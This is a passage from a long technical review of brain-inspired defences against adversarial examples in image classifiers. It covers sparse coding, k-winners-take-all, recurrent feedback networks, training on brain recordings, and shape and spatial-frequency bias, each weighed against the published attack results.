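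Nayebi and Ganguli's second argument doesn't depend on hidden gradients. Saturated networks, like brains, have a few strong connections and many close to zero. Under the maximum norm, an attack can change each input by up to ε, so it can shift a weighted sum by up to ε times the total absolute size of the weights. A hundred weights of 0.1 have a total size of 10, while four weights of 0.5 have a total size of 2, although both sets have the same L2 size. Concentrating the weights therefore reduces how far an attack can shift a linear classifier's output. This wasn't enough to protect a whole network, since Brendel and Bethge's networks developed similar weights and could still be fooled.

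### Units that compete to explain the image

In a feedforward layer, each unit responds to its own pattern regardless of what the other units are doing. In sparse coding, units compete to account for the image. Neuroscientists introduced the idea to explain how V1 represents natural images efficiently. The layer looks for activities a that minimise

‖x − Da‖² + λ‖a‖₁

Here x is the image, each column of D is one unit's pattern, and Da is the image that the active units rebuild together. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises total activity, so the best solution uses few units. *The Selectivity and Competition of the Mind's Eye in Visual Perception* (2020) uses a solver called the Locally Competitive Algorithm, in which each unit has an internal voltage u that changes over time. For patterns of length 1, the rule is

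du_i/dt ∝ d_i·x − u_i − Σ (d_i·d_j) a_j, summed over the other units j

The first term is the match between the image and the unit's pattern d_i. The sum is inhibition from other active units, which is stronger when their patterns are more similar to d_i. The unit's activity a_i is zero until its voltage passes λ/2, and then equals the voltage minus λ/2.

Suppose two patterns overlap by 0.8, λ is 0.2, and the image is exactly the first pattern. Two ordinary filters would respond with 1 and 0.8. With competition, the first unit settles at 0.9 and inhibits the second by 0.72. The second unit's voltage is then 0.08, below its threshold of 0.1, so it stays silent. Competition has made the second unit more selective by stopping it from responding to an image that the first unit matches better.

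This silence gives some protection, because the most effective small perturbation must reach an L2 size of 0.033 before the second unit responds. But once both units are active, they are more sensitive than ordinary filters. The same perturbation then raises the second unit's activity by 1.67 per unit of L2 size, while an ordinary filter's response can change by at most 1. With an overlap of 0.99, the rate would be about 7, because the layer must magnify a tiny difference in the image to distinguish two nearly identical patterns.

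For this reason, mathematical guarantees for sparse coding depend on how much the patterns overlap. *Architectural Adversarial Robustness* (2020) explains that repeated optimisation can be provably insensitive to input noise that a single feedforward pass might amplify, and that the guarantee is stronger when the largest overlap between patterns is small. In *Structural Extensions of Basis Pursuit* (2022), Szeghy, Aslan and colleagues extended one such guarantee to groups of units and to whole layers, but they tested only shallow networks, on artificial data and MNIST. The theory covers perturbations that are small relative to the thresholds and overlaps, so it may not cover every perturbation within a standard size limit for photographs.

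Two other papers from 2020 connect sparse coding to biology. Paiton and colleagues studied the selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks, and Kim and colleagues used sparse coding to model biological immunity to adversarial examples. Testing such a network properly requires an attack that accounts for every step of the competition, because every step affects how the final activities depend on the image.

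### Keeping only the strongest responses

A cruder form of competition keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the others to zero. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) used this rule in place of the usual ReLU in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*. With k = 2, the values 5.0, 4.1, 4.0 and 1.0 become 5.0, 4.1, 0 and 0. If the third value rises by 0.2, the output becomes 5.0, 0, 4.2 and 0. This tiny change gives the next layer a very different input, which may also change which values that layer keeps.

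Xiao and colleagues wanted these jumps. They proved that in a wide enough layer even small changes to the image are very likely to change the winners, and they argued that this would make an attacker's gradient useless. Earlier defences had also hidden gradients, but attackers could get around them with a smooth approximation. Xiao and colleagues thought such an approximation would fail here because its errors would build up from layer to layer.

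On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 with ordinary training reached 13.1% robust accuracy when it kept only the top 10% of values, compared with 0% with ReLU. With adversarial training, keeping the top 10% raised robust accuracy from 43.6% to 50.7%.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested the released networks at 8/255. Over 400 steps of PGD, the loss jumped about without reliably rising, and the attack seemed to find adversarial images by chance. A plot of the network's scores near a clean image showed a series of plateaus, so the gradient at any point described only the plateau it was on. Tramèr and colleagues therefore estimated the average slope around the image from 20,000 randomly perturbed copies and used this estimate to choose each of 100 attack steps.

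This attack reduced accuracy to 0% for the network with ordinary training and to 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. The second figure is lower than adversarial training achieves without the defence. Adversarial training works only if its own attack finds damaging images, and the jumps had prevented the attack from finding them.

Xiao and colleagues had also tried adversarial images computed on other networks, which left their ordinarily trained network with 62.6% accuracy. But Tramèr and colleagues point out that even the best transferred attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they can't disprove a claim of 13% or even 50% accuracy. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) adds that the original tests left out an attacker who has the training data and can query the network.

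The failure of this defence does not rule out competition in general. In sparse coding, the activities change continuously as the image changes, provided the solution is unique, whereas in k-winners-take-all they can jump after a tiny change. The defence got its scores from hidden gradients, which are a separate property from brain-like competition.

### Layers that learn without labels

Brains also learn differently from most networks, and the search for biologically inspired mechanisms of robustness (Holzhausen, Merlin and colleagues, 2025) extends to learning rules. A Hebbian rule strengthens a connection when the units at both ends are active together. One stable version, for a unit with inputs x_i and output y = Σ w_i x_i, is

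change in w_i = η y (x_i − y w_i)

where η sets the speed of learning. If the inputs average zero, the unit gradually comes to respond to the direction in which they vary most.

The rule uses no labels, so it doesn't learn a fragile pattern just because that pattern predicts the right answer. In the earlier made-up example with two measurements of cats and dogs, it would learn the robust measurement A, because A varies far more than B. But the layers after a Hebbian layer usually still learn from labels. If any trace of B gets through, those layers can amplify it, and an attacker can use it.

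Principal component analysis of a layer's responses to many images ranks patterns of activity by variance. In many neural models, the nth largest variance is roughly proportional to n^(−α), so a larger α means variance falls faster with n.

If the patterns with less variance encode finer details, the response is smoother when variance falls faster from one pattern to the next. In a simple model with a stimulus that varies along one dimension, the nth pattern oscillates n times as fast as the first and has variance proportional to n^(−α), so its contribution to the squared sensitivity is proportional to n² × n^(−α). For 1,000 patterns, raising α from 2 to 4 reduces the sum of these contributions from 1,000 to 1.6, but reduces the total variance by only a third.

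That calculation describes average sensitivity in one layer. An attacker looks for the worst direction through the whole network, and later layers may depend heavily on a pattern with little variance. So measuring a brain-like spectrum can't replace testing the network with an attack.

### Feedback that corrects a first guess

Predictive coding is a theory in which higher brain areas predict the activity of lower ones, and the errors in those predictions update the higher areas. If the predictions reflect what normal images look like, repeated correction might remove an adversarial perturbation.

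Huang, Gornet and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback*, built a version called CNN-F. An ordinary forward pass produces class scores. A second pathway runs backwards from those scores and generates the features that an early layer should contain. The network then moves its stored features h part of the way towards the generated features g:

h_new = h + η(g − h)

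It repeats the forward pass from there and makes similar corrections in the later layers. With the step size used on CIFAR-10, η = 0.1, a feature with a value of 10 and a predicted value of 6 moves to 9.6. The feedback also determines whether each unit passes on positive or negative inputs.

The predictions depend partly on the first guess, so if the first pass is badly fooled, the network could generate features for the wrong class. Huang and colleagues feed back the full set of scores instead of a single label, which keeps some of the uncertainty in that guess. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, networks with no adversarial training corrected some of their mistakes over several rounds of feedback.

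For CIFAR-10 they combined feedback with adversarial training. They attacked either the first pass alone or the full computation over all rounds, and measured the network's accuracy after feedback. The table shows the results at 8/255, including those for SPSA, the gradient-free attack also used on Saccader. An ordinary CNN has only one pass, so the two attacks are the same for it.

| Attack | Ordinary CNN | CNN-F, final output |
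|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 78.7% |
| PGD on the first pass | 42.3% | 48.9% |
| PGD through all rounds | 42.3% | 49.4% |
| SPSA on the first pass | 66.6% | 68.8% |
| SPSA through all rounds | 66.6% | 51.5% |

Based on each network's lowest score, feedback improved robust accuracy by 6.6 points. Some of that gain may come from the training, which also rewarded CNN-F for making the generated features of attacked images match those of clean ones.

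The full PGD attack should have been clearly stronger than the attack on the first pass, because it targeted the output that the researchers scored. Huang and colleagues give two reasons why it wasn't. The switching units have no usable gradient, so the attack had to approximate one, and repeated rounds make the network deeper. Depth is a less convincing reason for the CIFAR-10 network, which used only two rounds. Yue and colleagues' retinal filter lost its advantage once gradients could pass through it, even though their recurrent version had 600 layers.

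The SPSA results are more worrying. SPSA was a weaker attack than PGD on the ordinary CNN, leaving accuracy 24 points higher. On the complete CNN-F it came within about 2 points of PGD, and it left CNN-F 15 points less accurate than the ordinary CNN. This suggests that the approximate gradients were poor and that a better attack on the full loop could push CNN-F's accuracy below 48.9%.

Another version of CNN-F, which averaged its answers over all rounds, kept 68.8% accuracy under the full PGD attack but only 44.6% when PGD attacked the first pass. Ignoring the feedback lowered accuracy 24 points further than including it, which is a strong sign of gradient masking. Huang and colleagues suggest choosing such settings when an attacker can't see the intermediate rounds, but a white-box attacker can see them.

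### Feedback added to a trained network

Choksi, Mozafari and colleagues (2021), in *Predify*, added feedback to two networks that other researchers had already trained on ImageNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0. They froze the original weights and trained feedback connections to reconstruct each layer's activity from the layer above, using clean images and no labels. At each time step, layer n updates its activity e_n by

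e_n(new) = β·F + λ·B + (1 − β − λ)·e_n − α·G

F is the signal from the layer below, B is the prediction from the layer above, and e_n on the right is the layer's previous activity. G is the gradient of layer n's error in predicting the layer below. The default settings were β = 0.8, λ = 0.1 and α = 0.01. If F = 12, B = 8, e_n = 10 and G = 5, the new activity is 9.6 + 0.8 + 1.0 − 0.05 = 11.35.

The forward signal dominates and the input image stays fixed, so an adversarial perturbation keeps driving the network at every step while feedback works against it. With random noise, feedback moved the reconstructed images closer to the clean originals over time and improved accuracy.

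The default settings did not improve the overall score on a standard set of 19 kinds of image damage, although tuned settings did. ResNets were harder to improve. Feedback made them more resistant to noise when the researchers tuned it separately for each type of noise, but they struggled to find one setting that worked for all types. A defender has to fix the settings before the attacker chooses the perturbation.

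Choksi and colleagues measured how often targeted adversarial attacks succeeded on 1,000 images that each network classified correctly at every time step. Success rates generally fell over the time steps, with some reversals. They also tried HopSkipJump, an attack that uses only the network's final label, on 100 images with EfficientNetB0. This is a useful check because the attack doesn't need gradients, but 100 images is a small sample, and attacks of this kind need many queries to work well.

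The charts show changes relative to the original feedforward network, whose robust accuracy is normally about zero at standard budgets. A network can therefore still be easy to fool after the attack's success rate falls. Choksi and colleagues acknowledge that their networks fall well short of the best defences, and suggest adding adversarial training.

### Why unhurried people are not fooled

Elsayed and colleagues proposed that feedback might explain why their adversarial images stopped working on people who had more time. Huang and colleagues cite that experiment as evidence that altered images can fool people who lack recurrent feedback. The experiment did not isolate feedback, so it can't establish this.

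CNN-F reproduces part of the pattern. Perturbations aimed at its first pass sometimes fool that pass but lose their effect as feedback continues, much as perturbations computed on feedforward networks influenced people only when they had little time to look. Elsayed and colleagues offered two interpretations, that feedback makes the system more robust or that it only makes the system vulnerable to different images, and both predict this result.

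An attack through all the rounds could distinguish the two interpretations, but the best one available relied on approximate gradients. The SPSA results tend to support the second, at least for CNN-F, because attacking the complete loop worked much better than attacking only its first pass.

The evidence from people is also mixed. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo's larger perturbations, which came from networks without feedback, had about the same effect on people who saw the images for 100 or 800 milliseconds. If feedback generally removed adversarial perturbations, the longer exposure should have weakened the effect. Feedback may still remove weaker perturbations, or those that match human perception less well. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Choksi and colleagues showed their attacked images to people, so it is unknown whether perturbations computed through a feedback network would fool someone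 with plenty of time to look.

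## Training networks to match brain recordings

Artificial foveas, V1 filters and feedback loops each copy part of the visual system. Engineers can also leave a network's design alone and train it to respond to pictures the way a brain does. They can do this without knowing which part of the visual system makes vision robust, but they need recordings of a brain's responses to thousands of pictures and a way to compare neurons with artificial units that don't correspond to them one to one.

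### Measuring the mismatch

The training loss has two terms:

L = task error + λ × mismatch

The task error is the usual classification loss. The mismatch grows as the network's responses differ more from the recorded ones, and λ sets the weight of the mismatch.

The simplest way to measure the mismatch is to add an output layer that predicts the recordings from the network's internal activity, and to take the average squared error of its predictions. Another way is to compare which pictures the brain and the network treat as similar. Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, take the list of all the neurons' responses to image i, subtract the average list over all images, and divide the result by its length. This gives a vector e_i of length 1. The similarity of images i and j is

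S_ij = e_i · e_j

which ranges from −1 to 1. The same calculation on a layer of the network gives a second table of similarities, and the two tables have the same size even if the brain area has 8,000 neurons and the layer has 500 units. The mismatch for one pair of images is

[arctanh(S_ij, network) − arctanh(S_ij, brain)]²

The arctanh function stretches the scale near 1 and −1, so a gap between 0.90 and 0.95 counts for more than one between 0.10 and 0.15.

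Suppose two neurons respond to pictures of two cats and a truck with (8, 6), (6, 8) and (1, 1) spikes. Subtracting the average response, (5, 5), gives centred responses of (3, 1), (1, 3) and (−4, −4). The similarity between the responses to the two cats is (3×1 + 1×3)/(√10 × √10), or 0.6. The network layer has three units, each of which responds to only one of the pictures, so every pair of pictures is equally different in that layer.

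| Pair | Brain similarity | Network similarity | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cats | 0.60 | −0.50 | 1.54 |
| First cat and truck | −0.89 | −0.50 | 0.80 |
| Second cat and truck | −0.89 | −0.50 | 0.80 |

The average mismatch is 1.05. The two cats contribute most, so training would mainly push the network to represent them more alike.

Centred kernel alignment is a closely related measure. It multiplies the two tables of centred dot products entry by entry, adds up the results, and divides the total by the square root of the product of the two tables' sums of squared entries. It equals 1 when the tables are proportional, and 0.76 for these three pictures.

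Li and colleagues argue that training a network to match similarities constrains it more than training it to predict responses, because a linear output layer can undo many distortions. For instance, the layer could multiply a faint signal by 100, so the network might predict the recordings well from activity that its classifier barely uses.

### Mouse V1

Li and colleagues recorded from mice because genetic tools let them measure about 8,000 units in V1 at once. The mice ran on a treadmill with their heads fixed while greyscale ImageNet photographs, shrunk to 64 × 36 pixels, appeared for half a second each. The mice saw 5,000 photographs once and 100 others ten times each.

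A neuron's response to a single showing of an image is very noisy. For the repeated photographs, similarities computed from single showings had a correlation of 0.39 with the averages over repeats. The researchers therefore trained a small network to predict each neuron's response from the image, the mouse's pupil and its running speed, and used the predictions in place of the recordings. This raised the correlation to 0.73. They then averaged the similarity tables over eight recording sessions.

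They then trained a ResNet-18 on grey CIFAR-10 images. Each training step used one batch of CIFAR-10 images for the task error and one batch of image pairs from the mouse experiment for the mismatch. Training also determined which of five layers to match, usually an early one.

Li and colleagues report the median size of the smallest perturbation that changed the label, over 1,000 test images, rather than robust accuracy. To find these perturbations, they used PGD for the maximum norm and, for the L2 norm, an attack that follows the boundary between two classes. The table converts the maximum-norm results to the 0–255 scale.

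| Target for the mismatch | Median, maximum norm | Median, L2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64/255 | 0.09 |
| Features of VGG19, an ordinary network | 0.71/255 | 0.11 |
| Mouse similarities, shuffled | 0.77/255 | 0.11 |
| Mouse similarities | 0.87/255 | 0.13 |
| None, with adversarial training | 7.4/255 | not given |

Training with the mouse data raised the median by about a third, while adversarial training made it more than 11 times as large. The network trained with mouse data still misclassified at least half the test images under attacks with a budget of 1/255, an eighth of RobustBench's budget for CIFAR-10. The researchers acknowledge the gap and suggest combining the two methods. They point out that adversarial training targets one kind of perturbation, whereas their loss improved robustness under both norms without using any adversarial examples.

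The shuffled table assigned the same similarity values to the wrong pairs of pictures, so it contained no information about what mice see. Training with it still produced roughly half of the gain. The rest of the gain, about 0.1/255 under the maximum norm, therefore depended on the mouse's actual responses.

The recordings helped more against random noise. At the highest noise level, the network trained with them got about 50% of images right, compared with about 20% for the ordinary network, though it was slightly less accurate on clean images. Using the raw recordings without the predictive model did not produce the same improvement.

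### Monkey V1 and IT

Other groups used recordings from animals whose vision is closer to ours. *Limited but consistent gains in adversarial robustness by co-training object recognition models* (Guo, Choksi and colleagues, 2024) describes two of these studies. In one, Safarani and colleagues (2021) trained a VGG19 to classify images and predict recordings from monkey V1 at the same time. The network became more robust to 14 kinds of image distortion and more sensitive to the salient regions of objects. However, robustness to distortions poorly predicts robustness to attacks, as the comparison of VOneNets with and without noise showed.

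Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2022) used centred kernel alignment to match a network to recordings from monkey inferior temporal cortex (IT), at the far end of the ventral stream. IT is the natural area to copy if the aim is to reproduce what the brain uses to recognise objects. As in the mouse study, the network became more robust, in this case to white-box attacks. Its pattern of errors also became more like people's.

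### Human brain scans, area by area

Shao, Ma and colleagues (2024) asked in *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness* whether later visual areas make better targets than earlier ones. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity in small blocks of tissue. Their main results come from one person, who had viewed 9,841 photographs, most of them three times.

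For each of seven brain areas, the researchers trained one network to predict the brain scans from the photographs. They then trained a ResNet-18 to sort ImageNet photographs into 50 categories while a second output layer matched the predicted scans. They removed that second layer, which has no effect on the label, before attacking the network.

All seven networks were more robust to PGD than the controls. Training with V1 or V2 gave about the same robustness, V4 gave more, three later areas (LO, VO and PHC) gave more still, and TO gave the most. The order was similar with AutoAttack and with data from three other people. It also held on CIFAR-100, but the gains were smaller.

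Shao and colleagues plot each network's accuracy under attack as a fraction of its clean accuracy. This shows how the networks rank but not whether any lost clean accuracy. A network that falls from 80% to 20% scores 25%, and one that falls from 60% to 18% scores 30%, even though the second classifies fewer attacked images correctly. None of their 16 networks was adversarially trained, so the study can't compare the best brain-trained network with that standard defence.

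The ranking has other possible explanations. TO had the cleanest scans and the most accurate predictions, so it may have been the best target because it was measured best, a possibility Shao and colleagues raise. TO is also a motion-sensitive area that researchers seldom study in connection with object recognition, so its first place is surprising under a theory about the ventral stream. All seven areas also had to match the same layer, the last one before the classifier, where the network has averaged away most information about position. V1 carries a lot of detail about position, so that layer may suit it badly. In the mouse study, networks that could match V1 with any layer usually used an early one. A fairer test would add noise to the TO data until they were no cleaner than the V1 data, and match each area to the layer that suits it.

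### Brain waves from ten people

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp. It is much cheaper than fMRI or implanted electrodes and can track brain activity over hundredths of a second, but it locates that activity only roughly. Guo, Choksi and colleagues used recordings from ten people who had viewed 16,540 photographs in 1,654 categories. They trained a ResNet-50 to predict each photograph's category and the voltages recorded at 17 electrodes and 100 moments, a total of 1,700 voltages per photograph.

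The researchers tried 24 ways of attaching the prediction layers. They trained each design separately on data from ten people, with three random starts per person, for a total of 720 networks. They then compared each network's accuracy under attack with that of an ordinary ResNet-50. One of the best designs gained 8.0 percentage points under L2 PGD, 4.4 under maximum-norm PGD and 7.6 under a third attack. One of the weakest gained 1.9, 1.2 and 1.3 points under the same attacks.

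These figures are averages over many attack budgets, most of them tiny. Of the ten budgets in the maximum-norm average, seven were no larger than 0.001 on a 0–1 pixel scale, or about a quarter of one step on the 0–255 scale. At such budgets, a network can score higher under attack just by being more accurate on clean images, and the measure doesn't correct for this. With only nine training photographs per category, any extra training task might improve accuracy on clean images. For comparison, adversarial training raises a ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy under attack by about 35 points at a budget of 4/255.

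Networks that predicted the EEG better also tended to gain more robustness, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.61 depending on the attack. The link was strongest for voltages recorded about a tenth of a second after the picture appeared. But the 24 designs differ in which layers feed the EEG predictions, and designs that used two late blocks of the network tended to do well on both measures, so the choice of layers could produce much of the correlation even if better prediction doesn't cause robustness.

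Predictions were most accurate for electrodes over the earliest visual areas, but accuracy at electrodes slightly further forward was more closely related to robustness. This fits the idea that later processing matters more for robustness, although scalp electrodes can't separate brain areas well.

### Whether the brain data matter

An extra training target could make a network more robust regardless of what the target contains, because it prevents the network from devoting all its capacity to patterns that predict the label, many of which are fragile. To show that the brain data itself helps, training on brain recordings therefore has to improve robustness more than training on a meaningless target of the same kind. Studies disagree about how large this difference is.

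| Study | Control target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Shuffled similarities | About half the gain |
| Li and colleagues | Features of an ordinary VGG19 | A third to half the gain |
| Shao and colleagues | Responses to a different picture | About as fragile as with no target |
| Shao and colleagues | Outputs of an untrained network | About as fragile as with no target |
| Guo, Choksi and colleagues | Shuffled or random EEG | Some gain, but less than with real EEG |

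Differences in how the researchers shuffled the data may explain part of the disagreement. Shao and colleagues seem to have paired each picture with a new, randomly chosen response every time the network saw it. No network can learn such pairings, so the best it can do is predict the average response. The extra output layer can do that without using the image, so this control hardly constrains the rest of the network. The other two groups appear to have used a fixed shuffle, in which each picture keeps the same wrong response. This control is more demanding because training can push the network to memorise the pairings.

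The untrained network is the better of Shao and colleagues' controls because it always gives the same output for the same picture. Training to match it did not help, which suggests that a consistent target is not enough. But the untrained network has not been trained to recognize objects. Comparing brain scans with a target from a network that has, like the VGG19 in the mouse study, would show whether the scans add anything that a second competent classifier would not.

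Guo, Choksi and colleagues note that shuffled recordings have also helped in several earlier studies, and say the reason deserves separate research. General statistics of neural activity may be enough to help. They describe an experiment in which Nassar and colleagues (2020) used no recordings during training and only pushed the variances of a small network's responses towards the power law seen in mouse visual cortex. This improved robustness to one-step attacks and PGD.

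None of these three studies trained a network to match the responses of an adversarially trained network instead of brain recordings. This would be a useful benchmark because those responses would be robust and free of measurement noise. If even these responses produced only small gains, the problem would be more with the method than with the brain data.

### The shape of the responses

Shao and colleagues favour a geometric explanation for their results. A brain area's responses to different views of a cat form a continuous surface, which neuroscientists call an object manifold. (Salvatore and colleagues' perceptual manifolds are sets of images, not responses.) In early areas, the manifolds for cats and dogs are tangled together. According to a long-standing theory, each later area separates them further, until a flat boundary can divide them. A small change to a picture then leaves its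 response on the correct side of the boundary.

Separating the responses to different classes can't by itself protect a network from adversarial examples. If a layer doubled all its responses, those to cats and dogs would be twice as far apart, but every perturbation would also move the response twice as far. Robustness depends on the distance to the decision boundary relative to how far a small change in the image moves the response.

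Shao and colleagues searched near each picture for the point where a network's loss changed fastest. They found that this maximum rate of change was lower in networks trained on brain data, and lowest in those trained on data from later brain areas. They could make ordinary networks equally smooth with weight decay, a standard method that keeps a network's weights small. But at the same smoothness, the brain-trained networks still withstood more of the adversarial images computed on an undefended network, and were more likely to classify by shape when an image combined one object's shape with another's texture. Smoothness is therefore probably not the whole explanation, although resistance to transferred images may partly reflect how much a network differs from the one used to compute them.

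A 2025 revision of the paper, retitled *Probing Human Visual Robustness with Neurally-Guided Deep Neural Networks*, developed the geometric account further. According to the summary in a follow-up by Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, the brain-trained networks had more compact and more separable categories, and giving a network only the coarse features of the human geometry was enough to reproduce the pattern of gains. If so, much of the fine detail in the recordings may be unnecessary for these gains.

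### Testing a simpler mechanism

The 2026 study tests a rival explanation, that matching a network to brain recordings works by changing which spatial frequencies the network relies on. A spatial frequency is the number of light and dark cycles that fit across the image, up to 112 for an image 224 pixels wide. Earlier researchers had attributed the effect to low frequencies, which carry coarse shapes. Others had found that people recognise objects mainly from a band of 28 to 56 cycles, called the "human channel".

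Shao, Ren and colleagues estimated which frequencies each network relied on by attacking it and measuring how the strength of the successful perturbations was spread across frequencies. Across ten networks from the fMRI study, the share in the human channel had a rank correlation of 0.98 with robustness. The correlation was 0.87 for the share below 3.5 cycles and −0.81 for the share in the finest detail.

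They then trained new networks to rely on each band. An image is a sum of striped patterns, and randomly shifting the stripes of one frequency destroys the information they carry without changing their strength. The researchers shifted the stripes of every frequency outside the chosen band in 30% or 50% of the training images, and trained each network from five random starts.

The networks came to rely more on the chosen band, but those steered towards the human channel became less robust than ordinary networks, and stronger steering reduced their robustness further. Steering towards both bands also reduced robustness, while steering towards low frequencies alone improved it modestly at most. In a comparison matched to the fMRI study, one network shifted towards low frequencies up to four times as far as the brain-trained networks had, yet it was only as robust as the network trained on area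 LO, which ranked low in robustness.

So a property can correlate almost perfectly with robustness without causing it. The same problem arose when V1 similarity predicted robustness among ordinary networks. Shao, Ren and colleagues conclude that the shift in frequencies is mostly a by-product of learning brain-like responses. They imposed the shift through the training pictures, and they accept that building it into the network's structure might work differently. The result also weakens the case that blur explains human robustness, but it doesn't establish the geometric account, which needs an equally direct test.

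### Copying neurons that are themselves sensitive

Training an ordinary network to match recordings from monkey IT could make it more robust, though perhaps not if the network is already adversarially trained. Small perturbations can strongly change the firing of IT neurons, but the IT sites that Guo, Lee and colleagues recorded were still far less sensitive than an ordinary network's units.

The losses in these studies don't train networks to match the neurons' sensitivity, meaning how much a response changes when a photograph changes slightly. Li, Shao, Guo, Choksi and their colleagues all compared responses to ordinary photographs, and two systems can agree on every photograph used in the recordings while responding very differently to slightly altered versions.

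The number of photographs is also small. A single linear unit that takes a 224 × 224 colour image as input has 150,528 weights, and the 8,859 photographs on which Shao and colleagues trained their fMRI predictors give at most 8,859 equations for them. That leaves at least 141,669 independent directions in which an attacker could change the image and the recordings don't constrain the unit's response. A deep network has far more freedom than a linear unit. The predictive models can supply targets for any number of new photographs, but they are neural networks too, and their predictions beyond the recorded photographs depend on whatever they happened to learn.

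Such a loss can reasonably be expected to transfer only coarse structure, such as which kinds of picture the brain treats as alike. This fits the small gains and the finding that coarse geometry was enough to reproduce them. A network could learn that structure and still have many fragile directions that the recordings didn't cover.

Recording the brain's responses to slightly altered photographs would directly measure its sensitivity to small changes, but it would take a lot of time. If an alteration shifts a neuron's average response by a tenth of the standard deviation across repeated showings, an experimenter needs about 800 showings of each version to measure the shift to within half its size. If the recordings only confirmed that the response should stay the same, a network would learn little from them that it couldn't learn from adversarial training, which needs no brain recordings.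 They would be more useful for identifying the small changes that the brain does respond to, because a robust network shouldn't learn to ignore those.

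## Training networks to use the features people use

Brain recordings are slow to collect and cover relatively few pictures. Engineers can also make a network's vision more human-like by changing its training images, for example by removing cues that people ignore or by imitating what an infant sees, or they can train it on people's judgements. None of these methods changes the network's architecture, so its gradients are ordinary. Gradient masking is therefore less of a worry than in networks with noisy neurons or feedback, and a standard attack is a fairer test.

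### Shape against texture

A network could correctly label a photograph of a cat from either the cat's outline or its fur. To find out which one networks use, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 images in which the outline and texture suggest different objects, such as a cat with elephant skin. They used style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface pattern of another. People saw each image for a fraction of a second and picked one of 16 categories. The researchers told them there was no right or wrong answer.

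The score counts only answers that match one of the two cues:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

If a network names the shape in 20 pictures, the texture in 60 and something else in 20, its shape bias is 25%.

| Viewer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

People still showed a substantial shape bias even when the researchers told them to ignore the shape and name the texture. The experiment is good evidence that networks and people use different features, because it tests what each responds to without relying on an adversarial attack.

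The texture bias comes largely from the training images. Geirhos and colleagues created Stylized-ImageNet by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. To check that this had removed the texture cues, they used a network limited to patches 9 pixels wide. Its top five guesses included the correct class for 70.0% of images when it was trained and tested on ordinary photographs, but for only 10.0% when it was trained and tested on repainted ones. Training a standard ResNet-50 on the repainted images instead of the originals raised its shape bias from 22% to 81%, with no change to its design.

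### Whether shape bias makes a network harder to fool

The full title of the 2018 paper says that increasing shape bias improves robustness, but the researchers tested only distortions such as noise and low contrast, not adversarial attacks. Even for distortions, the link is unclear. On a standard set of 15 kinds of image damage, where a lower error score is better, the ordinary ResNet-50 scored 76.7, the strongly shape-biased network trained only on repainted images scored 77.3, and a third network trained on both ordinary and repainted images scored 69.3. Strong shape bias therefore didn't guarantee a better score, though the network trained only on repainted images was at a disadvantage because it got only 60.2% of clean photographs right, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary one.

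*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) describes a counterexample to the claim that shape bias improves robustness: a training method from earlier work raised shape bias without improving robustness to corruption. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) likewise treats the causal link as only a hypothesis, because the training methods that raise shape bias also change the images in other ways.

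In the VOneNet experiments, which came closer to an adversarial test, training on stylised images and adversarial noise helped a ResNet-50 a lot on corrupted images but hardly at all under weak PGD attacks.

Adversarial training does raise shape bias. According to *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020), adversarially trained networks choose shape about 67% of the time, compared with about 25% for standard networks. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) compared five ResNet-50s and found that shape bias increased with the strength of the adversarial training. This is probably because a small perturbation can overwrite fine texture more easily than it can redraw an outline, so adversarial training favours outlines. Shape bias doesn't necessarily make a network robust,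 though, because the way it recognises outlines can itself be easy to disrupt.

These shape-biased networks were also less tolerant than people of other changes to an image. Networks with stronger adversarial training did worse on randomly degraded images, and rotating the images by 90 degrees cut the networks' accuracy by 50%.

### The band of detail used for recognition

People and networks also rely on different scales of detail. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues measured this in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023) using critical band masking, a method that began in hearing research. They added noise to images at one range of spatial frequencies at a time. Even weak noise impairs recognition if it is at frequencies the viewer relies on, while noise at other frequencies has little effect.

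The researchers converted ImageNet photographs to greyscale, reduced their contrast to 20%, and added noise in one of seven frequency bands, each an octave wide (its highest frequency was twice its lowest). For each band, they found the noise strength at which a viewer's accuracy at sorting the photographs into 16 categories fell to 50%. They fitted a bell curve to the viewer's sensitivity across the bands. This curve describes the viewer's "channel", and its width at half its height is the channel's bandwidth.

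The bandwidth was 1.0 octave for 14 people, with the peak at about 28 to 56 cycles per image. Earlier experimenters had found similar widths for recognising letters and striped patterns. The bandwidths of 76 networks ranged from 2.3 to 6.0 octaves, so the widest channel covered nearly all of the seven octaves tested. A three-octave channel with the same centre as the human one would run from 14 to 112 cycles per image, so noise on either side of the human band would disrupt a network with that channel but not a person.

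Networks with narrower channels tended to have a stronger shape bias, and bandwidth alone accounted for 29% of the variation. But among adversarially trained networks, accuracy under PGD rose and the channel widened further as the training budget increased, which is the opposite of what we would expect if a narrow, human-like channel protected networks from attack. The 6.0-octave channel belonged to one of these networks. Adversarial training thus makes a network's bandwidth less like that of people, even though it makes its use of shape more human-like.

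Subramanian and colleagues still suggest that narrowing the channel might make networks more robust. But in a later experiment by Shao, Ren and colleagues, steering networks towards the human band made them less robust.

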